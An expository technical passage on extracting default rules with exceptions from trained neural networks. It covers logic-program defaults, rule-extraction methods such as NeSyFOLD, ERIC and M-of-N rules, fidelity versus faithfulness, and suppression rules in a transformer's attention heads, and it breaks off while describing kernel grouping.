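# Extracting default rules with exceptions from trained neural networks

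## Default rules, neural networks and what an extracted rule is about

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a list of if-then rules that a person can read. Some methods produce default rules, which yield their conclusion when their conditions hold and no listed exception applies, as in "a bird flies, unless it is a penguin". Extracting default rules combines two lines of work that began separately. Logicians started to formalise reasoning with exceptions in the late 1970s, and by 1995 there were enough methods for extracting rules from neural networks to warrant a survey. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbolic structure to explain deep networks and found that rule sets and decision trees were still the most common form of explanation.

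### What a trained network computes

A classifier assigns each input, say a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, say "kitchen" or "bedroom". A neural network does this with layers of simple computing elements called units. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function f. The result is the unit's activation:

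a_j = f(Σ_i w_ij · a_i + c_j)

Here a_i is the activation of unit i in the previous layer, w_ij is the weight on the connection from i to j, and c_j is the constant. The first layer receives the input directly. The last layer has one unit per class, and the network outputs the class whose unit has the highest activation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which small filters called kernels move across the image and respond wherever a certain visual pattern appears.

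Nothing in this procedure ensures that an individual unit stands for something people have a word for. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, networks often pack more features into a layer than the layer has units, so one unit may respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Anyone who wants readable rules therefore needs to find statements about units that imply the outputs, and also find out what those units respond to.

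### Defaults and their logic-program form

In classical logic a single penguin refutes "all birds fly". Weakening the sentence to "all birds that are not abnormal fly" does not help much, as Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) point out in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. Before applying it to a particular bird, one must prove that the bird is not abnormal, and usually nobody has the information to do that. People apply such rules anyway and take the conclusion back if they learn of an exception. A logic that allows this is non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove an old conclusion.

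Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed one of the standard formal treatments. A default in Reiter's sense has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

If one knows the prerequisite, and nothing one knows contradicts the justification, one may infer the conclusion. For birds, with "¬" for "not":

bird(X) : ¬penguin(X) / flies(X)

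Suppose we know only that Tweety is a bird. "Tweety is not a penguin" is consistent with this, so the default lets us conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, the justification no longer holds and we withdraw the conclusion.

Checking consistency is the costly part. In full first-order logic, no algorithm can confirm every conclusion that a set of defaults supports. Logic programs put a much cheaper test in its place. Each prerequisite becomes an ordinary condition and each justification of the form ¬β becomes "not β":

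`flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).`

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". "Not" is negation as failure, so "not penguin(X)" counts as true when the program cannot derive penguin(X). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) illustrates the underlying assumption with a travel agent who tells a client that there is no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk because the database lists none. The agent could be wrong if the database is incomplete.

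Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023), in *NeSyFOLD*, use exactly this translation in what has become the best-known pipeline for extracting default rules from image classifiers. A raw rule from it looks like this:

`target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).`

The numbers 3 and 54 refer to kernels. An image falls into class 2 when kernel 54 is active, kernel 3 is inactive and the exception ab1 does not apply. Negation as failure is harmless here because every kernel has some activation for every image, so the facts are complete. It becomes misleading if someone renames kernel 3 "bed". "Not bed(X)" then reads as "there is no bed in the picture", although it only means that kernel 3 stayed below its threshold.

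The symbol ab1 is an abnormality predicate, an auxiliary symbol that stands for the exception to a rule. It has rules of its own, and these can have exceptions in turn. An example in the encyclopedia runs three levels deep: mammals by and large do not fly, bats do, and baby bats do not. As a program:

```
grounded(X) :- mammal(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- bat(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X) :- baby(X).
```

Anyone who later discovers another kind of flying mammal adds one more rule for ab1 and leaves the first line alone.

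Unrestricted use of "not" can cause problems, however. The pair "p if not q" and "q if not p" fits two different situations equally well, and "p if not p" fits none. Reiter's defaults have the same problem. In an example from Brewka and colleagues, professors normally teach, department chairs normally do not, and Professor Jones is both. The two defaults support two incompatible sets of conclusions, and nothing in the theory favours either.

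Stratified programs avoid this. Apt, Blair and Walker identified this class of programs, which excludes certain combinations of recursion and negation, in the 1980s. A program is stratified if every predicate can be given a level so that the conclusion of each rule is at least as high as its plain conditions and strictly higher than any condition under a "not". In the bat program, ab2 can have level 0, ab1 level 1 and grounded level 2. Evaluation starts at the lowest level, so ab1 is settled before any rule tests "not ab1". A stratified program has one standard model, whichever valid assignment of levels is used. This is important for a classifier because an image has to produce one set of conclusions. That set may still contain two classes, so NeSyFOLD puts its rules in an ordered list and uses the first one that applies.

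### Why exceptions are worth having

Default rules are appealing partly because they are familiar. People state many norms and categories as defaults (stop at a red light, unless a police officer waves you through), and Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, finds the same kind of reasoning in medical diagnosis and the interpretation of experiments. A specialist can compare an extracted default with the one they would have given themselves.

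The other part is length, which one can count. An earlier workshop paper by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, also called *NeSyFOLD*, gives a rule set for telling kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms apart. Its first rule, with the exceptions that belong to it, comes to this in abbreviated form, where c1, c2 and so on are kernels labelled "cabinet" and cts is one labelled "countertop, toilet, sink":

```
kitchen :- c1, not ab1, not ab2, not ab3.
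ab1 :- not c4, not c8.
ab2 :- bed1, not c2.
ab3 :- cts, not c5, not c6.
```

That makes eleven conditions. Without abnormality predicates, one has to list every way to escape all three exceptions. There are two ways to escape ab1, two to escape ab2 and three to escape ab3, so the list has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 flat rules of four conditions each, or 48 conditions. A default with m exceptions, each made of two conditions on different units, takes 2m + 2 conditions in the nested form and 2^m rules in the flat form. With five exceptions, the nested form has 12 conditions and the flat form has 192.

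Padalkar and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of conditions, citing experiments by Lage and colleagues in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret. But this count doesn't measure nesting, which leads readers to make mistakes. The workshop paper paraphrases the kitchen rule in English as requiring cabinets, no countertop-toilet-sink combination and no bed. This is simpler than the rule but strictly false, because under the second exception an active bed kernel blocks "kitchen" only while c2 is inactive.

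### Where an extraction method gets its evidence

In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) classified existing methods by how much of the network's interior each one uses, and their classification is still current.

Pedagogical methods run the network on many inputs, record the outputs and learn rules from those input-output pairs alone. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes an early example, TREPAN, which queries a network and grows a decision tree that approximates it. Such methods work on any classifier because they don't depend on its internal workings. For the same reason, their rules carry no information about those workings, so two networks with identical outputs but quite different internals would get the same tree.

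Decompositional methods use the internal units. They derive rules for individual units, often from the weights, and chain these together into rules for the whole network. They depend on the architecture, so a method built for one type of network may be useless on another. Eclectic methods use both the internal units and the network's input-output behaviour. NeSyFOLD is probably best classed as eclectic, because its conditions are internal activations, but it learns how they combine from a table of many images and never uses the weights between the kernels and the output.

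### Three things a rule set can describe

The finished rules may describe the original network, a hybrid model that keeps the network's lower layers and replaces the final ones with the rules, or the labelled data, which records how human annotators sorted the images. Where a method gets its evidence does not settle which of these the rules describe.

A toy case shows how far these can come apart. Take a network with two units just below its output, one that responds to beds (activation b) and one that responds to bathtubs (activation t). It outputs "bedroom" when b is greater than t and "bathroom" otherwise. An extraction method counts a unit as active above 0.5 and produces a single default, with "bathroom" as the answer whenever the default does not apply:

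`bedroom(X) :- bed(X), not bathtub(X).`

| Image | b | t | Original network | Hybrid with the rule | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary bedroom | 0.9 | 0.1 | bedroom | bedroom | bedroom |
| 2. Ordinary bathroom | 0.1 | 0.9 | bathroom | bathroom | bathroom |
| 3. Bathroom with a daybed | 0.9 | 0.6 | bedroom | bathroom | bathroom |
| 4. Bathroom with a heap of towels | 0.8 | 0.1 | bedroom | bedroom | bathroom |
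| 5. Bedroom with only a cot | 0.4 | 0.1 | bedroom | bathroom | bedroom |

The rule is true of the hybrid on every image, because it is all the hybrid computes from the two units. It is false of the original network on image 3, where the network treats a bathtub only as graded evidence against a bed, while under the rule a bathtub excludes a bed entirely. The rule still agrees with the annotators on that image. On image 4, the rule matches the network, but both are wrong according to the annotators.

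Published claims can conflate these objects. Padalkar and colleagues present their rule set both as a global explanation of the original network's predictions and as part of a model that replaces that network. The second description is true by construction, but the first is an empirical claim that could be false. What the rules describe also depends on the labels used to train the rule learner. It fits the network if each training image is labelled with the network's output, but if the labels come from humans, it fits the data as represented by the network's units. This distinction matters more as the field moves towards mixed designs. Among their 273 studies, Stan and colleagues count 123 hybrids of some kind and 79 that extract rules from a trained network.

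### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Two numbers can be used to roughly distinguish the objects. Let x_1, …, x_n be test inputs with human labels y_1, …, y_n, and let N(x) and R(x) be the outputs of the network and the rules.

accuracy of R = (number of i with R(x_i) = y_i) / n

fidelity of R to N = (number of i with R(x_i) = N(x_i)) / n

In the toy case, the rules and the network both have an accuracy of 3/5, but they disagree on two images out of five, so the rules' fidelity is also 3/5. The two accuracies set bounds on fidelity. If the network is right on 95% of inputs and the rules on 90%, they must agree on at least 85% and can agree on at most 95%. When both accuracies are lower, the bounds are too wide to be useful.

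Fidelity measures how closely the rules' outputs match the network's, not whether the rules describe how the network reaches them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the usual terms for this distinction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reaches its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst kind to give that judge.

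Fidelity is useful as a test of faithfulness mainly for showing that a rule is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg trace its use as a test to an assumption they find throughout the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The toy case gives reason to doubt that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. On images 1, 2 and 4, the network and the rule give the same outputs, but the network compares two numbers with each other, while the rule compares each number with a threshold.

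They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor should the tests use human labels, since an explanation has to cover the model's errors as well as its successes. The network misclassifies image 4, for example, and adding an exception for towels would make the rules more accurate but less faithful to the network.

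Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, somebody still has to check that claim. Such a check is reasonable for a hybrid model. Its rules give the true last step of each prediction, but the layers that decide whether "bed" is active are as opaque as before.

They regard perfect faithfulness as out of reach, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must deviate from it somewhere. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, which may vary across tasks and across regions of the input space. This suits default rules, because a default may describe a network closely on ordinary kitchens and badly on the few images that trigger its exceptions.

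## Reading rules directly off the weights

A unit adds up its weighted inputs, so switching on an input with a large enough negative weight turns the unit off. A rule that describes the unit then needs an exception for that input. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) shows that feed-forward networks of on-off units (those whose signals run only from input to output) are equivalent to Horn programs if all their weights are positive. Horn programs are sets of rules without any "not". In such a network, an extra active input can add conclusions but never remove one, so the rules need no exceptions.

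For example, a unit y might have three on-off inputs, a, b and c, with weights 3, 1 and −2. It fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 1.5.

| a | b | c | Sum | y fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

Without a, the sum never gets above 1, so every rule for y needs a. With a on, the sum starts at 3 and only c can pull it down. It pulls it below the threshold when b is off (3 − 2 = 1) but not when b is on (3 + 1 − 2 = 2). So y follows from a by default, and the exception is c without b:

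```
y :- a, not ab1.
ab1 :- c, not b.
```

Input b can't make y fire by itself. It only restores a conclusion that c would otherwise cancel. Some negative weights have no effect on the rules. If the weight of c were −1, the sum with a on would never fall below 2, and "y :- a" would describe the unit completely.

The two flat rules "y :- a, b" and "y :- a, not c" cover the same three firing cases, also with four conditions. Nothing in the weights favours one version over the other, so when someone reads a as the rule and c as the exception, part of that structure comes from the format they chose.

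Balkenius and Gärdenfors had already interpreted inhibition as the withdrawal of a conclusion in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (1991). They studied networks whose units act on each other until the activity settles. They held the input units at their given levels and counted whatever was active after settling as a conclusion. In their smallest example, neuron 2 excites neuron 3, and neuron 4 inhibits neuron 3 more strongly. The network activates neuron 3 when the input is neurons 1 and 2, but not when neuron 4 is added to the input.

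Balkenius and Gärdenfors also asked whether such inferences obey cumulativity, a law many logicians expect of non-monotonic reasoning, which says that adding a conclusion to the premises should leave the other conclusions unchanged. They found a network that breaks it. Two inputs excite each other, and each also excites a separate unit. These two units strongly inhibit each other, so whichever receives its signal first suppresses the other. The conclusions therefore depend on which input came first, even though each input implies the other. In simulations of networks that combine inputs differently, so that no input can block another, cumulativity always held, but they did not prove that it must.

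### Sound rules, complete rules and shortest rules

The table above covers every combination of inputs. A unit with n on-off inputs has 2^n combinations, over a billion for n = 30. To avoid testing them all, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) defines a partial order on the input vectors, with pruning rules that reduce the search and simplification rules that shorten the result.

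The three-input unit shows why an order helps. Replace c with its opposite, c′ = 1 − c. The firing condition 3a + b − 2c > 1.5 becomes

3a + b + 2c′ > 3.5

and all the weights are now positive. Place one input vector above another if it has all the same inputs switched on and at least one more. If a vector makes the unit fire, so does every vector above it, and if it fails to, so does every vector below it. Start at the top, with all three on: the sum is 6 and the unit fires. One step down, {a, c′} gives 5 and {a, b} gives 4, so both fire, but {b, c′} gives only 3. This failure also rules out b alone, c′ alone and the empty vector, with no further tests. That leaves a alone, which gives 3 and fails. Five tests have settled eight cases, and the lowest vectors that fire, {a, b} and {a, c′}, are the two flat rules.

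Starting with full rules and simplifying them gives the same result. Writing one full rule for each firing case gives three rules with nine conditions in total. The rules "a, b, not c" and "a, not b, not c" differ only in b, so they merge into "a, not c". The two rules in which a and b are both on differ only in c, so they merge into "a, b". This leaves two rules with four conditions in total.

Garcez and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete for what they call regular networks. Roughly, these are networks where one such ordering works all the way from the inputs to the output. Sound means that every extracted rule is true of the network, and complete means that the rules cover every conclusion the network produces.

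Many networks with hidden layers are not regular, because an input can support the output through one hidden unit and oppose it through another. A network that fires when exactly one of a and b is on must work this way, since a supports the output when b is off and opposes it when b is on. Garcez and colleagues point out that such networks still contain regular subnetworks, and they extract rules from each subnetwork and then combine them. An earlier technical report, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 1998), states that the combined rules remain sound but the method is not complete.

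Combining rules can lose cases. Suppose an output unit y fires when the activations of two hidden units add up to more than 1.5, and an extraction method counts a hidden unit as active if its activation is at least 0.5. The activations of two active units can then add up to anything from 1 to 2. The rule "y if both are active" is false when both activations are 0.6, so a sound method has to leave it out. The method then misses inputs where both activations are 0.9 and y does fire.

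With default rules, missing a rule can also lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose a method found "y :- a, not ab1" for the three-input unit but missed the rule for ab1. The program could then never derive ab1, so "not ab1" would always be true, and the program would wrongly conclude y when a and c are on and b is off. A default is therefore sound only if its list of exceptions is complete. A soundness guarantee alone is enough for flat rules whose conditions can be checked directly on the inputs, but rules with abnormality predicates need a further argument.

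In tests on traditional examples and real-world problems, Garcez and colleagues found that the rules could reach very high fidelity to the network. Giving up completeness therefore need not reduce fidelity much in practice, at least for networks like theirs.

Even a complete extraction may not produce a unique set of rules. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the full input-output table of a small network and look for the program that reproduces it with the fewest conditions. If the rules contain no "not", only one program that reproduces the table has no redundant parts, and it is also the smallest. Their algorithm finds this program by going through the inputs from the fewest active units to the most, adding a rule only when no earlier rule covers the case.

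Once the rules may contain "not", uniqueness fails. In one of their examples, lightly rewritten here, a network has inputs p, q and r, and every smallest program they give for it contains these two rules:

```
out :- not p, not r.
out :- p, r.
```

One firing case remains, with q and r on and p off. Either "out :- q, r" or "out :- q, not p" covers it. Each choice brings the program to six conditions, and no smaller program exists. Both programs match the network on every input, but they give different explanations for this case. Under the first rule, the network fired because q and r were both on, and under the second, because q was on and p was off.

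Finding a smallest program also takes a lot of computation. Lehmann and colleagues give an exhaustive search and a faster, greedy method that repeatedly adds whichever rule corrects the most remaining cases. Two runs of the greedy method on the same table produced programs of 17 and 14 conditions because they broke ties differently. Default rules depend on "not", so they are among the programs for which the network's behaviour may not determine the rules.

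### Error and complexity in deep networks

An exact rule set may be no easier to read than the network. In the worst case it is a lookup table with a row for every input. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) therefore gave up exactness in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* and measured how much error one has to accept for a given gain in simplicity.

They use M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions hold. An example is "2 of {a, b, not c}". Such a rule amounts to a unit whose weights are all 1 or −1. For each rule R, they compute

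E(R) = share of test inputs on which R and the unit disagree

C(R) = log(M · (N choose M)) / log(largest possible value of M · (N choose M))

L(R) = E(R) + β · C(R)

The product M · (N choose M) is the number of conditions needed to write the rule in flat form. The parameter β sets the penalty for complexity, and the method picks the rule with the lowest L. It ranks a unit's n inputs by the size of their weights and considers only rules that use the strongest ones, so it tests about n² candidates instead of exponentially many. When inputs are strongly correlated, this shortcut can miss the best rule.

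A complexity penalty can remove exceptions, as the three-input unit shows. No M-of-N rule fits this unit exactly, because a matters more than b and c, while an M-of-N rule counts all its conditions equally. Odense's thesis gives another unit with the same problem. Several rules get seven of the eight cases right, including "2 of {a, b, not c}", which has the maximum complexity of 1, and "1 of {a}", which has complexity 0. With any positive β, the selected rule is therefore "y if a", the default without its exception. The same is likely wherever exceptions are rare, because dropping one removes conditions and adds few errors.

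Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the trade-off with a unit in the first hidden layer of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The last column below follows from their complexity formula.

| Rule | Error | Conditions in flat form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 0.025% | 6,435 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.043% | 12 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.13% | 1 |

The rule with 12 conditions is nearly as accurate as the one with thousands. But even a very accurate description of this unit explains little about the network's classification. Knowing whether the unit is on or off gave an information gain of only 0.015 about the predicted label, and it was the most informative unit in its feature map.

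Results varied greatly from layer to layer. In the internal layers, the search often found no rule that was both accurate and reasonably simple, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. The final, softmax layer, which turns the last hidden activations into class probabilities, was much easier to describe with rules. Rules using as few as 3 of its 128 input units often agreed with the network on more than 99% of inputs. A poor search does not seem to explain the failures in the internal layers. On small networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez could compare their results with those of CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists, and their rules came close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

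The thesis version also finds, across different architectures, datasets and training methods, that generally only the final layer has a description that is both simple and accurate. It warns that errors accumulate when rules are chained through several layers. If the rules for each of five layers were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent and never cancelled out, the whole chain would be right about 77% of the time. These findings favour hybrid models like NeSyFOLD's, which use rules only at the top.

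### Keeping the weights in the logic

One can also avoid the approximation by allowing the logic itself to contain weights. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, attach a number to statements of the form "typical Cs are Ds". A positive number makes the statement more plausible and a negative number makes it less so. In their example, the statements about employees are:

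- Typical employees are young: −50
- Typical employees have a boss: 100
- Typical employees have classes: −70

Adding up the weights of a person's properties shows how typical they are as an employee. Bob and Tom are both employees, and neither is young. Bob has a boss and no classes, so he scores 100. Tom has classes and no boss, so he scores −70, which makes Bob the more typical employee.

A unit performs this same addition on its inputs, so a multilayer perceptron (a feed-forward network with one or more hidden layers) translates directly. Each unit becomes a concept, and each connection becomes a weighted default. The three-input unit becomes "typical ys are as" with weight 3, "typical ys are bs" with weight 1 and "typical ys are cs" with weight −2. These defaults go from the conclusion to the evidence, the opposite direction to "y :- a".

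Statements about typical cases also differ from the earlier rules in that they describe the inputs on which the unit responds most strongly, not where it stops firing, which the exception ab1 specifies. Of the three inputs that make y fire, the one with a and b on and c off has the highest sum, 4, so it is the most typical. "Typical ys are bs" is therefore true of this unit, although y also fires without b.

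Giordano and Theseider Dupré take a trained perceptron and a set of inputs, and treat a unit's activation on an input as the degree to which that input belongs to the unit's concept. They show that the resulting structure is a model, in the logical sense, of the weighted defaults, even when the network is not regular. But the translation is no more compact than the network, since a million connections yield about a million weighted defaults.

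In practice, this lets one pose questions in the logic and check them against the model. To test "typical Cs are Ds", one finds the inputs that rank highest for C and checks whether D holds for them. An answer set solver, which searches for the models of a set of rules with negation, can do this if activations are rounded to a finite set of truth values. A positive answer covers only the inputs in the model. Proving that the rule holds for every possible input is a separate task that takes much more computation.

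### Suppression in a language model

In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, exceptions can arise without a strong negative weight. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads let each token collect information from earlier ones. A head scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the tokens' contributions according to these shares.

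*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) derives rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The rules use features from sparse autoencoders rather than individual units. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any time. For each output feature of a head, the paper calculates two kinds of score from the weights. The value score measures how far an earlier token's feature raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly the current token's feature directs attention to that earlier token.

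A high attention score combined with a positive value score gives a skip-gram rule, in which the output feature becomes active if one input appeared earlier and another appears now. In Friedman and colleagues' example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". In an absence rule, an input suppresses the expected output, as "Montreal" would here. Counting rules apply when the output depends on how often an input has appeared. For instance, one first-layer feature tends to respond more strongly when "games" occurs several times.

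A real absence rule from the first layer concerns a feature that is active at the end of web addresses. In the notation of default rules, it comes to this:

```
feature :- now("com"), earlier("://"), not ab1.
ab1 :- earlier("twitter").
```

The scores show how the exception works:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

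The token "twitter" removes the feature's support by taking attention away from "://", since the attention shares must add up to one. The value score of "twitter" is almost zero, so the token barely counts against the feature directly. In the three-input unit, by contrast, c cancels a with a large negative weight.

Friedman and colleagues tested this kind of suppression by editing the text. For first-layer features, they took examples that matched a skip-gram rule and added one to four copies of the suppressing token in front. On average, the output feature became weaker with each added copy. This is good evidence that the suppression is real, but it also shows that suppression comes in degrees, which the all-or-nothing condition "not ab1" leaves out.

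It is harder to tell how common absence rules are. Friedman and colleagues say in one place that over a fourth of first-layer features have one, and in another that over a third do. Elsewhere they report a suppressing feature for most skip-gram features. Their test is also rough, because it looks only at the strongest pair of features for each output. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that match a skip-gram pattern also contain the suppressing feature. People who interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most will tend to miss these examples, because suppression keeps them out of that set.

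About 100 skip-gram rules alone were enough to describe a majority of the features well, though results were worse in higher layers. However, the test was poor at detecting missing exceptions. Its positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most strongly, and its negative examples were random texts on which the feature was inactive. Few random texts contain "://", "com" and "twitter" together, so a rule without its exception would seldom produce an error. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives more weight to predicting activations than to avoiding false predictions.

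Size is a problem here too, because the autoencoder for the inputs has 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues ranked only 10,000 candidate pairs. The resulting rules describe single features of single heads, and nobody has yet combined them into an account of the whole model, which would also have to include the layers between the attention layers.

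### Networks trained to be readable

For a single small unit, an exact reading costs little. For a deep network trained in the usual way, it is either too large to read or too expensive to find. Another option is to restrict training so that the finished network has an exact reading. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1:

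not x = 1 − x

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

A unit can compute these operations exactly if all its weights are −1, 0 or 1 and it clips its sum to the range from 0 to 1. If p of the weights are 1 and n are −1, a constant of 1 − p makes the unit an "and" over its inputs, with the negatively weighted ones negated. A constant of n makes it an "or". The rules for the three-input unit fit this scheme with one unit each:

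ab1 = max(0, c − b)

y = max(0, a − ab1)

Here the exception has its own unit, which connects to y with a weight of −1, and one can read the default rule directly from the connections and their weights.

Some deeper networks add a copy of a layer's input to its output. Leandro also proves that the units that merge the two always compute either "and" or "or" if their constants are −1 or 0. The proof covers only these merging units, so the layers between them may still compute something that fits neither operation.

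Getting the weights to become whole numbers is difficult. Leandro compared three training methods on six datasets, with ten trials each. Levenberg–Marquardt, a second-order method, tends to give exact formulas when it succeeds, but its successes ranged from all ten trials on one dataset to none on another. The other two methods always ended with whole-number weights, but their units usually matched no single operation, so a further procedure had to find the closest formula. Accuracy also suffered, with the Levenberg–Marquardt networks averaging 71.4% on MONK-3, an artificial robot-classification benchmark. Leandro also presents a readable formula for diagnosing heart disease with 85% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a results table in which all ten trials of the same method score 60%.

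Across all the datasets, only one formula was exact from start to finish. It came from the best MONK-3 network, which was right on 97.2% of the 432 test cases:

not (body_shape or jacket_colour)

Each name stands for one particular value of that attribute. Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise in the labels. But the rule that defines the benchmark also includes any robot with a green jacket and a sword, whatever its body shape, and the formula lacks this part. If the formula's two conditions are an octagonal body and a blue jacket, the missing part accounts for exactly 12 of the 432 cases, or 2.8%. The formula would then exactly describe a network that had failed to learn an exception, and none of the errors would be due to noise.

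## Turning activations into true-or-false facts

A rule like "bedroom if kernel 54 is active" only makes sense if kernel 54 is always either active or inactive, but in most networks activations lie on a continuous scale. Methods that learn rules from activations must first turn these numbers into true-or-false facts, and the rules can't recover information lost in this step.

### The table of facts in NeSyFOLD

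Padalkar and colleagues start with a trained network. Their experiments use VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. They run all the training images through the network and record the output of each kernel in the last convolutional layer. Since a kernel moves across the image, its output is a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows how strongly the kernel responded at each position.

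NeSyFOLD reduces each feature map to a single number, its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It then gives each kernel k its own threshold:

θ_k = α · m_k + γ · s_k

Here m_k is the mean and s_k the standard deviation of the kernel's norms over all training images. The experiments use α = 0.6 and γ = 0.7. A kernel counts as active on an image if its norm is above the threshold. This gives a table with one row per image and one column per kernel, where 1 means active and 0 means inactive. New images go through the same steps, with the thresholds from training.

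Suppose a kernel that responds to beds has these norms on a training set of just five images:

| Image | Norm | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.0 | 1 |
| B | 12.4 | 1 |
| C | 8.9 | 1 |
| D | 8.7 | 0 |
| E | 4.0 | 0 |

The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 4.02, so the threshold is 6 + 2.81 = 8.81. The norms of images C and D differ by only 0.2, but the images get opposite facts. A and C get the same fact, although A's norm is almost twice C's.

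"Active" therefore means roughly "responds strongly compared with the other training images". Without image A, the mean would be 8.5, the standard deviation about 2.99 and the threshold about 7.19. The kernel would then be active on image D, even though neither the image nor the network had changed.

The formula also doesn't depend on the classes or on how the network uses the activations. If a kernel has nearly the same norm on every image, its standard deviation is close to 0 and its threshold is about 0.6 times the mean, so it counts as active on every image. Its column then can't help tell classes apart, even if later layers use the small differences in norm.

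### ERIC and the cost of chaining layers

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) had used a simpler threshold, the kernel's mean norm. With the five norms above, that threshold would be 10, and image C would change from active to inactive. *ERIC* writes active and inactive as 1 and −1, which doesn't affect the rules.

ERIC also calculates the norm differently, by adding up the absolute values of the entries. Both methods give a norm of 6 for a feature map with one 6 and three 0s, but for a map with four 3s, NeSyFOLD's norm is still 6 while ERIC's is 12. ERIC therefore gives more weight than NeSyFOLD does to weak responses spread over a large area. Townsend and colleagues chose this norm because it gave higher fidelity in preliminary tests.

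Unlike NeSyFOLD, ERIC can cover several convolutional layers. It binarizes the kernels in all of them and learns rules for each kernel, using the kernels one layer down as conditions. The top-level rules predict the network's output rather than the human label. For a new image, ERIC measures activations only in the lowest of these layers and uses the rules to derive all the facts above it, so errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

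Townsend and colleagues tested this on a VGG16 network that distinguishes desert roads, forest roads and streets. They began with rules for layer 13 alone and added one layer at a time, down to layer 8. Accuracy fell as they added layers, presumably, they write, because they were binarizing more kernels. The program also grew exponentially. Each of these layers has 512 kernels, and to keep the number of rules manageable, they had to stop the learner earlier. It ignored any branch with less than 10% of its parent's images, compared with 1% in the single-layer tests.

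Even when ERIC uses only one layer, the choice of layer affects accuracy and fidelity. Both generally improved towards the top of the network, partly because rules that start at a lower layer also have to replace every layer between it and the output. Layer 10 was an exception and did better than its neighbours. Layers 10 and 13 both feed into a pooling step, which keeps only the strongest response in each small region. Townsend and colleagues suggest that pooling before binarization may help.

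A kernel can stay inactive even when the thing it responds to is in the picture. For example, one rule classifies a scene as a desert road if a grass kernel is active and three tree kernels are not. It misclassified a photograph of a forest road with visible trees, probably because there were too few trees to push any tree kernel above its threshold. The original network made the same mistake, so the rule may still describe the network well here.

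### One predicate for several kernels

Several kernels often respond to the same thing, and each is a noisy measure of it. Padalkar and Gupta (2023), in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore combine similar kernels before binarizing them. Their method, NeSyFOLD-G, builds a group around each kernel k as follows:

1. Find the ten images on which k has the highest norm.
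2. On each of these images, compare k's feature map with that of every other kernel by cosine similarity, which is 1 if one map is a scaled copy of the other and 0 if they don't overlap.
3. Average the ten similarities, and put every kernel whose average is above a chosen cut-off into k's group.
4. For each image, take the mean of the norms of all kernels in the group, and apply NeSyFOLD's threshold formula to these means.

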